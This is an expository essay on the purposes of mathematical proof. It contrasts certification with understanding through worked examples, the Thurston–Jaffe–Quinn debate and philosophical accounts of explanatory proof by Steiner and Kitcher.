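# Understanding and Certification as Purposes of Mathematical Proof

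## Two things a proof can do: guarantee a statement and explain it

A mathematical proof is a deductive argument whose conclusion anyone who accepts its starting points must also accept. The starting points are axioms, which mathematicians take as given, and results already proved from those axioms. A statement that has a proof is a theorem, and one that mathematicians believe but cannot yet prove is a conjecture. If a statement covers infinitely many cases, examples alone cannot prove it. For instance, adding many pairs of even numbers and getting an even sum each time does not prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even. The proof is that any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, and 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

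That line guarantees that the sum is always even. It also shows why, since two doubles add up to a double. It is hard to get the guarantee without the reason in so short a proof, but longer proofs often give only the guarantee. The philosopher Marc Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, notes that Greek mathematicians already distinguished proofs that explain a theorem from proofs that merely establish it. He also quotes the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, in which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole complained about proof by contradiction, the method of assuming that a statement is false and deriving an absurdity. They granted that a reader must accept such a proof, but objected that the reader learns that a thing is so without learning why. They thought knowing why was the main purpose of a science.

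### Informal and formal proofs

The proof about even numbers is an informal proof. Mathematicians normally write proofs this way, using ordinary language and symbols and leaving out routine steps. This one omits the law of arithmetic that allows the 2 to come outside the bracket, because any reader can supply it. A formal proof states every step in a precise artificial language, and each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so checking it takes patience but no insight.

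A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write formal proofs and check them mechanically. Its kernel is the small part that accepts or rejects each step. Most recent AI proofs use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research from 2013. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

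### Sixteen numbers on a keypad

A small example is enough to pull the guarantee and the explanation apart. Take the number pad of a calculator, without the zero:

```
7 8 9
4 5 6
1 2 3
```

Reading the three digits in any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad, first in one direction and then in reverse, gives a six-digit number. The bottom row gives 123321, or 321123 starting from the right. There are eight lines and two directions for each, so there are sixteen such numbers. An unsigned note in *The Mathematical Gazette* of December 1986 pointed out that all of them are divisible by 37.

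One proof consists of sixteen divisions:

| Line on the pad | Number | Divided by 37 | From the other end | Divided by 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 123321 | 3333 | 321123 | 8679 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 456654 | 12342 | 654456 | 17688 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 789987 | 21351 | 987789 | 26697 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 147741 | 3993 | 741147 | 20031 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 258852 | 6996 | 852258 | 23034 |
| 3, 6, 9 | 369963 | 9999 | 963369 | 26037 |
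| 1, 5, 9 | 159951 | 4323 | 951159 | 25707 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 357753 | 9669 | 753357 | 20361 |

Every quotient is a whole number and the list is complete, so this is a proof, and a perfectly good one.

Eric Nummela, in *No coincidence*, a letter to the same journal, proved the result differently. On the pad, a step to the right adds 1 to the digit and a step up adds 3. Equal steps along a straight line therefore change the digit by equal amounts, and the three digits on any line have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. (The difference d is 1 along a row and 3 up a column, 4 or 2 along the diagonals, and negative when the reading runs the other way.) The six-digit number is then

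10⁵a + 10⁴(a + d) + 10³(a + 2d) + 10²(a + 2d) + 10(a + d) + a.

Collecting the terms in a and d gives 111111a + 12210d = 1221(91a + 10d), where 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37. For 951159, a = 9 and d = −4, so the bracket equals 779, and 1221 × 779 = 951159.

Both proofs leave no doubt about the result. After the sixteen divisions, a reader knows that 37 divides every number on the list, but this still looks like luck. Lange traces the difference between the proofs to what strikes people about the result, which is that it holds for all sixteen numbers. The table checks the numbers one at a time, while Nummela's algebra treats them all alike, starting from a property they share because they come from lines on the pad. Philosophers dispute whether this is what makes proofs explanatory in general, but some of what the second proof adds is visible without a theory of explanation.

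The algebra strengthens the theorem by showing that the numbers are also divisible by 3 and 11. It also extends the theorem to digits that do not lie on a line on the pad. For example, 1, 3 and 5 are evenly spaced, so 135531 is divisible by 37 too. The algebra can also be used to look for exceptions. Suppose the third digit misses the even spacing by e, so that the digits are a, a + d and a + 2d + e. The third digit stands in the thousands place and the hundreds place, so the number becomes 1221(91a + 10d) + 1100e. Because 37 is prime and does not divide 1100, it divides the whole number only if it divides e. With single digits, e lies between −18 and 18, so e must be 0. A six-digit number of this mirrored form is therefore divisible by 37 exactly when its first three digits are evenly spaced. For instance, 124421 leaves a remainder of 27. Someone who had only the table might guess this rule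 but could not prove it from the table.

None of this makes the sixteen divisions less reliable. If anything, they are easier to check than the algebra, since a child with a calculator can do it.

### Certification and understanding

Certification means establishing, by any reliable check, that a statement has a valid proof, whether or not the checker understands why the statement is true. The check can be a referee reading the proof line by line, a calculator run over the sixteen divisions, or a proof assistant's kernel checking a formal proof. Because certification requires a proof, strong evidence for a conjecture does not certify it, even if the evidence convinces everyone in the field.

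Understanding a proof means grasping its ideas well enough to explain them, adapt them and reuse them. The argument about e in the previous paragraphs adapts Nummela's regrouping by adding one term. Understanding can be tested by asking a person to do such things, and it comes in degrees. A reader may follow every line of the algebra and still wonder where 37 comes from. It is a factor of 1221, which is 11 × 111, and 111 is 3 × 37. In base b, where place values are powers of b instead of powers of ten, the same regrouping produces the factor (b + 1)(b² + b + 1), which for b = 10 is 11 × 111. So the even spacing produces this factor, and 37 appears in it because people count in tens. Someone who sees this understands the proof better than someone who has only agreed to each step, though both would certify it.

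A person can also understand a statement without understanding its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand that, but even specialists need years of preparation to understand Andrew Wiles's proof. The difference matters in practice for formal proofs, because a kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. If the person who typed in the keypad theorem forgot the diagonals, the kernel would accept a proof about twelve numbers. The proof would be valid and the theorem true, but it would be the wrong theorem, and only somebody who understood the statement could notice. So a reader who relies on the machine to check the proof still has to understand what it proves.

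### Other purposes of proof

Mathematicians use proofs for more than guarantees and explanations. Michael de Villiers, a researcher in mathematics education, wanted an answer for pupils who ask why they should prove what they can already see. De Villiers (1999), in *The Role and Function of Proof with Sketchpad*, expanded an earlier list of three functions by A. W. Bell into six:

- verification, which concerns whether a statement is true;
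- explanation, which gives insight into why it is true;
- systematisation, which organises results into a deductive system of axioms, concepts and theorems;
- discovery, which yields new results;
- communication, which passes mathematical knowledge on;
- intellectual challenge, the satisfaction of constructing a proof.

He does not claim that the list is complete. In *Beyond Proving and Explaining*, Keith Weber adds proofs that justify a definition or a set of axioms, and proofs meant to illustrate a technique.

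In many cases, school geometry doesn't need proof for verification. When two straight lines cross, for example, no pupil doubts that the opposite angles are equal. De Villiers argues that a teacher who says the proof is there to make sure is giving a false reason, when the proof actually shows where the fact belongs in the system. In his example of proof leading to discovery, joining the midpoints of a kite's four sides produces a rectangle, as anyone can confirm by dragging the corners in Sketchpad, a geometry program. The proof relies on each side of the inner figure being parallel to one of the kite's diagonals, and the only special property of the kite it uses is that these diagonals cross at right angles. The same result therefore holds for every four-sided figure with perpendicular diagonals, even if none of its sides are equal, which dragging kites would not have suggested.

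De Villiers also argues that mathematicians are usually convinced of a theorem before they have a proof, since otherwise nobody would spend years looking for one. He repeats a remark by a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* that about half the proofs published there were incomplete or contained errors, although the theorems were essentially true. The figure is an editor's impression, reported second-hand, and deserves little weight. But if it is even roughly right, a published informal proof certifies less than people usually assume, and mathematicians must base their confidence partly on other things, such as the author's standing, tests of special cases and whether the result fits with what they already know.

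Most of these functions depend on a reader who follows the argument. For example, somebody had to notice that the kite's equal sides were not needed. Verification needs no reader, since a mechanical check can provide it. Systematisation is somewhere in between, because a library such as Mathlib can record which theorems depend on which, even where nobody has read the proofs that connect them.

### When a machine supplies the proof

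For most of the history of mathematics, anyone who certified a proof usually also understood much of it, because the only way to check a proof was to read it. AI provers, which are AI systems that produce formal or informal proofs, have weakened that link. The most prominent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could take in.

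If a machine's proof is checked but nobody understands it, people know that the statement is true but not why. Suppose that the table of checked divisions were the only proof for the keypad. People could still use the statement in other arguments, and any result proved on the condition that it holds would become a theorem outright. But they would not know that 1221 also divides all the numbers, or that even spacing is what matters. If somebody redesigned the pad or counted in another base, they would have to start dividing again.

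How much that lack matters depends on what a proof is for. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, asked in The Indian Express whether a theorem counts as proven if someone proves it in the woods and nobody can understand it. For the purpose of certification, it does if the check is sound. Sundararajan thinks a result contributes more than its statement because it also gives other researchers intuition, techniques and new perspectives. On that view, a theorem that has been certified but that nobody understands is true and usable, but most of the mathematical work remains to be done.

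The same question matters outside mathematics because it bears on human oversight of AI, meaning people's ability to judge a system's outputs, decide whether to rely on them, and correct the system when it goes wrong. Proof is an unusually favourable case because a person who could neither find nor follow a proof can still use a kernel to check whether it is valid. If that person understands the formal statement, this check may be all they need to rely on the theorem. It is not enough for correcting the system, because a certificate covers one statement and gives no information about how the system found the proof or what it will do with a task for which no kernel exists.

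## Thurston's argument that mathematicians want understanding

The best-known argument that mathematicians want understanding more than guarantees comes from William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982. He made it partly to defend himself. In July 1993, Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a topologist at Virginia Tech, complained in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* that some eminent mathematicians, including Thurston, were claiming theorems without publishing complete proofs. Thurston replied in the *Bulletin* in 1994. The same issue carried fifteen shorter replies, Atiyah and colleagues' *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994).

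### Jaffe and Quinn's complaint

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn say that mathematicians usually work in two stages. They first make guesses, using intuition and rough arguments, and then correct the guesses and make them reliable by proving them. Jaffe and Quinn call the guessing "theoretical mathematics", after theoretical physics, and compare proof to experiment. In their view, a proof makes a claim reliable, as an experiment does, and the work of finding one often turns up unexpected insights and facts. They therefore treat insight as a by-product of proof.

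Physicists in Europe had split into theorists and experimenters by about 1900, and Jaffe and Quinn saw the beginnings of a similar split in mathematics. String theorists were making striking mathematical claims without proof, and some mathematicians had started to imitate them. Jaffe and Quinn feared that this would damage whole fields because of how mathematicians give credit. Once somebody famous has claimed a theorem, they argued, a person who spends years supplying the missing steps gets credit only for filling in details, while the same work on an acknowledged conjecture would count as proving it. The gaps therefore stay open, outsiders cannot tell which results are safe, and people avoid the area. Their examples include the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation, and Thurston's geometrization theorem, a result about three-dimensional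 spaces. They wrote that Thurston had never fully published the proof and that his claim had become a roadblock for many investigators.

They would allow speculation but wanted authors to label it, using "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally putting a warning word in the title. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof, and wanted journals to stop printing announcements of results, except as summaries of full papers already accepted.

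### Thurston's premises

Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), objects that Jaffe and Quinn place all mathematical work on a single scale from speculation to rigour. He also distrusts the obvious opening question, how mathematicians prove theorems, because it assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. He prefers to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He admits that this wording is leading, and it does a good deal of the work. He does not number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

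1. Mathematicians succeed to the extent that they enable people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly.
2. The usual picture of mathematics, as a series of definitions, theorems and proofs, leaves out much of what that understanding consists of.
3. Mathematical results are reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and much less because anyone checks formal steps.
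4. Mathematicians who have a guarantee without understanding remain dissatisfied.

Conclusion: what mathematicians chiefly want from proofs is understanding.

Thurston concedes that it sounds almost circular to say that mathematicians advance the understanding of mathematics. He supports the claim by observing that people new to computers often print something like a table of the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for it and learn that they wanted understanding rather than a collection of answers. This is true of tables, but someone who has waited twenty years to learn whether a conjecture holds may want the answer itself very much. That objection would not have persuaded Thurston. In a later online answer, which appears in the AMS's *On the purpose of doing mathematics* (2011), he wrote that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, and he doubted that even Fermat's Last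 Theorem really mattered as a bare statement.

Thurston calls the usual picture the definition-theorem-proof model, in which mathematicians start from a few basic structures and axioms, state important questions about them as formal propositions, and look for a chain of deductions that proves or disproves each proposition. The model does not explain where the questions come from. Jaffe and Quinn add speculation to account for them, but Thurston thinks the improved model still leaves out how people understand mathematics. His example is the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. He lists seven ways to think of it: a ratio of infinitely small changes, a set of rules for manipulating symbols, a logical definition, the slope of a tangent line, a speed at an instant, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what appears when one magnifies the graph without limit.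 He then skips to an entry numbered 37, written in the language of advanced geometry, to show that the list need never end and that one person's clear picture intimidates another.

A simple case makes the point easier to see. The derivative of x² is 2x. By the logical definition, this means that for every positive number ε there is a positive δ such that the ratio of the two changes differs from 2x by less than ε whenever the change in x, written Δx, is smaller than δ in size and not zero. The ratio is

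((x + Δx)² − x²)/Δx = 2x + Δx,

so it differs from 2x by exactly Δx, and δ = ε will do. This is a complete proof. Now draw a square with side x and lengthen each side by Δx. The area grows by two strips, each x long and Δx wide, and by a corner piece so small that it hardly counts. The 2 in 2x comes from the two strips. For a cube there are three slabs, each with a face of area x², and the derivative of x³ is indeed 3x². The logical definition covers both cases, but the strips and slabs have gone from it. Thurston says that such differences begin to evaporate when people translate their ideas into precise formal definitions, unless they work hard to keep them.

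The same loss happens between a conversation and a paper. Thurston says one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in the same subfield in minutes. A talk on it takes an hour, and the published version takes 15 or 20 pages and perhaps days of reading. In conversation, people draw, gesture and ask about the step that puzzles them. When Thurston read a paper in a field he knew, he looked for the idea behind the formal text, and he often felt he could write out the details more easily than he could work out the published ones.

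#### Where reliability comes from

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Thurston found that mathematicians cited papers they had not read in full, that some accepted facts had no written source, and that experts knew certain published theorems to be false. He was suspicious until he asked questions and found that people could provide the explanations or refer him to someone who could. He concluded that mathematical knowledge exists mainly within a community and that documents support it. He also compares proofs with programs. A program must meet a far higher standard of correctness than a published proof just to run, and large programs still have bugs. Published mathematics is therefore far from formally correct, yet its theorems are generally reliable, so something other than formal checking must keep them reliable. Thurston suggests that it is critical thinking about the ideas. He says that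 people are bad at checking formal correctness but good at sensing where an argument is weak.

Mathematicians do not always catch errors in proofs. The historian Jeremy Gray, one of the fifteen respondents, recalls that the judges Karl Weierstrass and Charles Hermite, two of the leading mathematicians of the day, missed a major mistake in Henri Poincaré's prize essay on celestial mechanics, and Poincaré found the mistake himself.

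Thurston's illustration was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. Experts came to believe it from the high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn used this example against him in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994). They pointed out that in December 1993 the details were still inconclusive and the theorem still uncertain, and they insisted that written documents are primary. A referee's questions had exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in September 1994. The experts were right that the strategy was sound, although nobody yet had a proof, as Jaffe and Quinn said. The referee exposed the gap by thinking critically about an idea, as Thurston would expect, but needed the manuscript to do so.

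#### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thinks the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem or its proof. In his view, mathematicians wanted to understand the proof in addition to knowing that the theorem is true.

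Thurston was interpreting other people's motives, and some of their unease was plainly ordinary doubt about the proof. Morris Hirsch, a Berkeley mathematician, listed errors that readers had found in the published proof, noted that by 1981 an independent checker had covered only about 40 per cent of 400 key pages, and asked whether anyone should consider the theorem proved in the same sense as older results.

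Albert Schwarz, a mathematician and physicist at Davis, offers an example that involves much less doubt. Mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory, predicts that certain numbers in geometry coincide. By 1994 people had checked so many of these coincidences that Schwarz thought it almost impossible to doubt them, yet neither physicists nor mathematicians were satisfied, because they wanted to know the reason. This only partly supports Thurston. The predictions had no general proof, so the example shows that people want more than well-tested truth, but not that they would have been unhappy with a proof that gave no reason. The four-colour theorem had such a proof, but some mathematicians doubted it. Separating the wish for understanding from the wish for certainty would take a proof that everyone trusts but nobody understands, and in 1994 there was no good example.

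### Foliations and three-manifolds

Thurston's other evidence comes from his own career. He worked in two fields, treated them differently, and saw one empty and the other grow.

The field that emptied was the theory of foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together, near any point, like sheets in a stack of paper. Thurston entered the subject as a graduate student and soon proved a string of dramatic theorems, including an exact condition for when a space of the relevant kind has a foliation. He published the most important ones, but he could prove results faster than he could write them up. *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) mentions one that he decided not to publish because he was busy proving more. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of foliations because, they said, Thurston was cleaning the subject out. Some told him, as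 a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped choosing it, and Thurston moved on too.

Thurston denies that the subject had run out of questions. He blames his papers, which assumed background that few readers shared and included cryptic remarks, such as one that a certain quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He also blames his mistaken belief that his colleagues wanted only answers, in the form of powerful theorems they could apply. They also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to have theorems left to prove, since their profession rewards theorems.

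Thurston then turned to three-manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary three-dimensional space near every point. He conjectured that each of them can be cut into pieces with a standard geometry, very often hyperbolic geometry. In hyperbolic geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Two or three years later he proved the conjecture for a large class called Haken manifolds. Few topologists knew any hyperbolic geometry, so hardly anybody could have followed the proof. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, he found that he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but not to topologists, and there were some that nobody in the audience could have absorbed in an hour.

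This time Thurston put the shared background first. He wrote up notes from his graduate course, trying to convey how he thought, and posted them every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars in many places worked through them. He published definitions and ways of thinking, but he was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove, which left theorems for others to prove. By his account, many mathematicians acquired a working understanding of the subject, and some found new proofs of the geometrization theorem that led to further mathematics. He expected his own proof to become obsolete once somebody settled the general conjecture, which Grigori Perelman did in 2002 and 2003 by a different method, but topologists still use Thurston's concepts.

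#### How much the two cases show

Thurston was answering Jaffe and Quinn's accusation that he had harmed three-manifold geometry, so his report that the field flourished needs outside support. There is some support for his account of foliations. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) discusses the 1976 paper that supposedly ended the subject. In that paper's introduction, Thurston called for further work, preferably by the geometrical methods of his predecessors, because his own method made it hard to picture the foliations it constructed. He was therefore already concerned with what readers could picture long before the dispute. The 2019 work also describes unexpected recent theorems by Gaël Meigniez, which support Thurston's claim that questions remained. Scientific American's *The mathematical legacy of William Thurston* (2012) also reports that mathematicians steered their students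 away from foliations, although it may simply repeat Thurston's account.

The evidence on three-manifolds is more divided. Armand Borel, of the Institute for Advanced Study, thought that a lack of solid foundations and proofs had probably harmed Thurston's programme. He said it was the only one of his examples that mathematicians had not yet put right. Thurston reports that readers typically called his notes inspiring and beautiful, but said their seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section. A lively field can still have this problem, which would have been worst for people far from anyone who could explain the missing steps. Gray makes the same point about speculative work in general.

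Even if Thurston's account is accurate, his foliations and three-manifolds cases differ in several ways. In three-manifolds he explained more, published fewer theorems and left more credit for others. He was also better known by that time, and the subject included the Poincaré conjecture, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show whether mathematicians wanted understanding or theorems to prove. Jaffe and Quinn could cite part of the foliations story in support of their own view, since they too held that fields die when there is no credit left to earn.

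The cases count against one part of their diagnosis. Thurston published proofs of his main theorems on foliations, and mathematicians still left the field. He published much less of the proof for his work on three-manifolds, yet that field attracted people. So if his account is broadly right, complete proofs are not enough to keep people working in a field, and incomplete ones do not always drive them away. The cases also show that at least some mathematicians wanted something that proved theorems did not give them. But two cases from one career cannot show that most mathematicians want it above all else.

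### What Thurston granted

Thurston wanted mathematicians to take more care, and to make proofs so clear and simple that any weakness would be easy to find. He said he was not asking for a weaker standard of proof, but Jaffe and Quinn summarised him as recommending less emphasis on rigour, which is at best half of his view.

Thurston also welcomed formalisation, calling the attempt to write mathematics as formal proofs a very big but very worthwhile project. He predicted that mathematicians would routinely use interactive programs for it in not too many years, and Lean and Mathlib are recognisably what he had in mind. In the same passage he called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the present, and readers who quote only those words make him sound more hostile than he was. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says?*, observe that the remark is now out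 of date.

Thurston concedes that people sometimes want an accepted result only so that they can quote it and rely on it. Mathematicians quickly began using his own theorem on Haken manifolds this way, relying on what documentation existed, their trust in him and the opinion of experts to whom he had explained the proof. René Thom, another Fields medallist, thought it unethical to use a result in research without understanding its proof, unless one was trying to refute it. Thurston sets no such rule, so his position leaves plenty of room for certification. He claims only that certification is not the main thing mathematicians want.

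### Does proof have the same purpose as mathematics?

Even if mathematics aims at human understanding, it does not follow that proof does. Medicine aims at health, but a doctor uses a thermometer to measure temperature. Mathematicians might reach understanding through pictures, examples and conversation, and then use proof to check whether they have understood correctly.

Thurston's own examples fit this alternative uncomfortably well. The strips around the square show where 2x comes from, and the argument with ε and δ confirms it. When he read a paper, he took the idea from between the lines and treated the formal text as largely redundant. He says that mathematicians communicate ideas only partly through proofs. The philosopher David Corfield, who sides with Thurston, concludes in *Wittgenstein and Thurston on Understanding* (2006) that understanding is the goal and that proving a conjecture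 is a subsidiary means that may or may not help.

Saunders Mac Lane, an algebraist at Chicago, gave proof a much higher place. He recalled an evening on a roof in Riyadh in 1982 when he and the geometer Michael Atiyah compared how they worked. Mac Lane started from definitions and calculated with them to see what might be true. Atiyah thought hard about a vague situation and reached definitions only near the end. They agreed that the goal was theorems with proofs. For Mac Lane, understanding begins with intuition and passes through trial, error and conjecture, but nothing counts as mathematics until somebody has proved it. Atiyah was less strict in his reply. He noted that William Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was essentially faulty and that better analysts had to supply correct ones. He said mathematicians still gave Hodge the glory because they valued his insight more.

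Thurston needs evidence that mathematicians look for understanding in proofs themselves, not just in mathematics generally. Schwarz gives an example. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the length of a certain curve agreed to many digits with a kind of average of two numbers. He could have become as confident as he liked by calculating more digits, but he looked for a proof, and along the way he discovered properties of elliptic functions that Schwarz considers far more interesting than the original coincidence. Jaffe and Quinn could accept this example, since they had said that finding a proof often yields new insight. They disagree with Thurston about whether that insight is the purpose of proof or an added benefit, and Gauss's example is consistent with both views.

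Jaffe and Quinn's main answer to Thurston was that there are different levels of understanding. They argue that the level he describes is what a teacher hopes to give students, which is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not enough to apply or develop it. For that, people need full written proofs, which they call the whetstones that give mastery its final edge. They also make the fair points that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from what suited him, and that a complete proof contains techniques a summary would leave out. But the claim about levels does not fit three-manifolds, where people who had learned from the notes could do more than appreciate the subject, since they went on to find proofs of their own.

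#### Understanding as a condition of checking

Hanna and Larvor find a different argument at the centre of Thurston's essay. They say everyone agrees that understanding is desirable, and that Thurston's distinctive claim is that rigorous checking depends on it. A referee cannot judge a proof built from ideas that only its author understands, so Thurston had to teach a community to think about hyperbolic geometry before anyone could review his theorem. Hanna and Larvor compare this case with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Mochizuki built a large new theory for the proof. At the time Hanna and Larvor wrote, the few people who understood the theory were mostly his students and associates, so mathematicians elsewhere could not agree on whether the proof was right.

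In 1994, Thurston could also argue that mathematicians needed understanding to check proofs. Even Jaffe and Quinn should accept this reason, because here understanding serves certification. However, proof assistants weaken it. Once a kernel has accepted a formal proof and competent people have checked the formal statement, the community can rely on the theorem without a circle of readers who understand the proof. Anyone who still wants such readers has to want understanding for its own sake or for the new mathematics it makes possible. Thurston wanted it for both reasons.

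### Arguing from what a famous mathematician says

Hanna and Larvor count more than 900 citations of Thurston's essay across its four printings, many of them by philosophers and education researchers who quote a sentence or two as a fact about mathematics. They object that the essay is an argument made by one party to a dispute. They say its reasoning applies to pioneering research that has outpaced its reviewers, and has little direct relevance to school classrooms, where pupils learn material that others validated long ago. Equally distinguished mathematicians take the other side. The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, for example, turned to a proof assistant so that he would not have to go home worrying about mistakes in his work.

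The fifteen replies of 1994 do not show which view is more common. Richard Palais explained in his *Editor's column* (1994) that he had written to people Jaffe and Quinn had named, sometimes critically, and to others he knew to have definite opinions. He warned that this selection favoured dissent and that nobody should read the replies as a referendum. Jaffe and Quinn reported that most of the reactions they received were very favourable, but people who agree with an article are also more likely to write to its authors.

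Surveys are a better guide to what mathematicians think, and Hanna and Larvor use several to show how much they differ. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians how well each of twenty adjectives described a short proof from a book of proofs chosen for their beauty. The answers fell into three distinct groups, and a majority placed the proof below the midpoint for beauty. In a repeat of the survey, the researchers told half the participants which book the proof came from, and the pure mathematicians who were told rated it more beautiful than those who were not. In another study, 29 of 109 mathematicians judged an undergraduate-level calculus argument valid and 80 judged it invalid. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos asked professors about conclusions drawn from a graph in a class. Very few accepted a conclusion that depended on the graph's exact shape, but just over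 half accepted one that would survive a small distortion of the drawing.

The disagreement over the calculus argument partly supports and partly challenges Thurston's view of reliability. It confirms that people are poor at checking a written proof for correctness. But trained readers also disagreed about an elementary argument, which casts doubt on a system that relies on their judgment. The participants answered alone, though, without the discussion that Thurston thought was mainly responsible for reliability, and the study doesn't show how carefully they read.

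None of these surveys asked mathematicians what they want from a proof. They give good reason not to rely on one person's account of a whole profession, but no reason to think Thurston misread the geometers he worked with. He was also more cautious than many who quote him. He thought the pattern he described varied a good deal from field to field, and that in more algebraic fields, written documents might come much closer to conveying how mathematicians in the field think.

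## What makes a proof explanatory

If mathematicians want understanding from proofs, as Thurston held, it should be possible to say which proofs give it. Gila Hanna, who works in mathematics education, distinguishes proofs that prove from proofs that explain. In *Challenges to the Importance of Proof*, she calls promoting understanding a key function of proof in mathematics and its main function in the classroom. Her distinction is easy to recognise in examples but hard to define. The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed a definition in 1978, and philosophers have argued about it and its rivals ever since, often testing them on the same small theorem.

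### The sum of the first n numbers

The theorem is that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, which is 4 × 5/2.

One proof uses mathematical induction, a method for proving that a statement holds for every positive whole number. It has a base case, which shows that the statement holds for 1, and an inductive step, which shows that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1. The truth for 1 then gives the truth for 2, which gives the truth for 3, and so on without end. Here the base case is 1 = 1 × 2/2. For the step, suppose that the first k numbers add up to k(k + 1)/2. Adding the next number gives

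k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2,

which is the formula with k + 1 in place of k.

The other proof pairs the terms. Write the sum S forwards, and then backwards underneath:

S = 1 + 2 + ... + (n − 1) + n

S = n + (n − 1) + ... + 2 + 1

Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so 2S = n(n + 1) and S = n(n + 1)/2. The same idea works with counters. For n = 4, the x's below are one copy of the sum and the o's are the other, and together they fill four rows of five:

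```
x o o o o
x x o o o
x x x o o
x x x x o
```

Anyone using the inductive proof must already have the formula n(n + 1)/2, and the proof does not show where it came from. Pairing the sum with its reverse produces the formula. This gives n columns that each add up to n + 1, and the total is halved because the sum appears twice. Lange (2009), in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, quotes Hanna's verdict that the inductive proof is acceptable but does not show why the formula holds. He also quotes the philosopher James Robert Brown, who thinks the inductive proof probably explains more than a picture does.

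### Steiner's characterising properties

D'Alessandro's survey of the debate, *Explanation in Mathematics*, describes Steiner's account as the most influential. Steiner starts from the old idea that people explain a thing's behaviour by deriving it from the thing's nature. In mathematics, he replaces "nature" with a characterising property, which singles out one object within a family of similar objects. On his account, a proof explains if it uses a characterising property of something mentioned in the theorem and makes it evident that the result depends on that property. To test this, one substitutes a different member of the family into the proof, and the theorem should then fail or change in a way the reader can follow.

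*Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes one of Steiner's own examples, a proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction a/b equals it. If √2 were a/b, then a² would equal 2b². Squaring a number doubles how often each prime occurs in its factorization, so 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and an odd number of times in 2b². The two sides therefore cannot be equal. If 4 replaces 2 in the argument, the contradiction disappears, as it should, because √4 is a whole number. If 5 replaces 2, counting factors of 5 in the same way shows that √5 is irrational.

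The pairing proof does well on this test. It relies on the numbers being evenly spaced, so that from each column to the next the upper row gains exactly what the lower row loses. With the first n odd numbers, every column adds up to 2n and the numbers add up to n². With 1, 2, 4 and 8, the columns add up to 9, 6, 6 and 9, so the argument fails. The inductive proof adapts less well. It can confirm that the first n odd numbers add up to n², since n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)², but only after someone has guessed n². For this reason, Steiner thought that inductive proofs usually do not explain.

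Steiner never says what counts as a family or a characterising property. Even spacing does not single out 1, 2, ..., n, because 3, 5, 7 are evenly spaced too. Starting at 1 and rising in steps of 1 does, but most of the proof doesn't need it. Whether the proof meets Steiner's condition therefore depends on how one describes it. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu add that some apparently explanatory proofs are about arbitrary objects, which have no property to single them out. Erik Weber and Liza Verhoeven defend a narrower version of the theory, which applies to contrastive questions such as why √2 is irrational when √4 is not. Their version still covers Steiner's examples, but it is no longer a general account of what makes proofs explanatory.

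### Kitcher's argument patterns

Philip Kitcher developed a theory of explanation for science and meant it to cover pure mathematics too. On his view, people explain by unifying, which means deriving many results from few argument patterns. A pattern is an argument template with blanks to fill in. Kitcher's "explanatory store" is the set of patterns that systematises a field's accepted results most efficiently. A proof is explanatory if it follows a pattern from the store.

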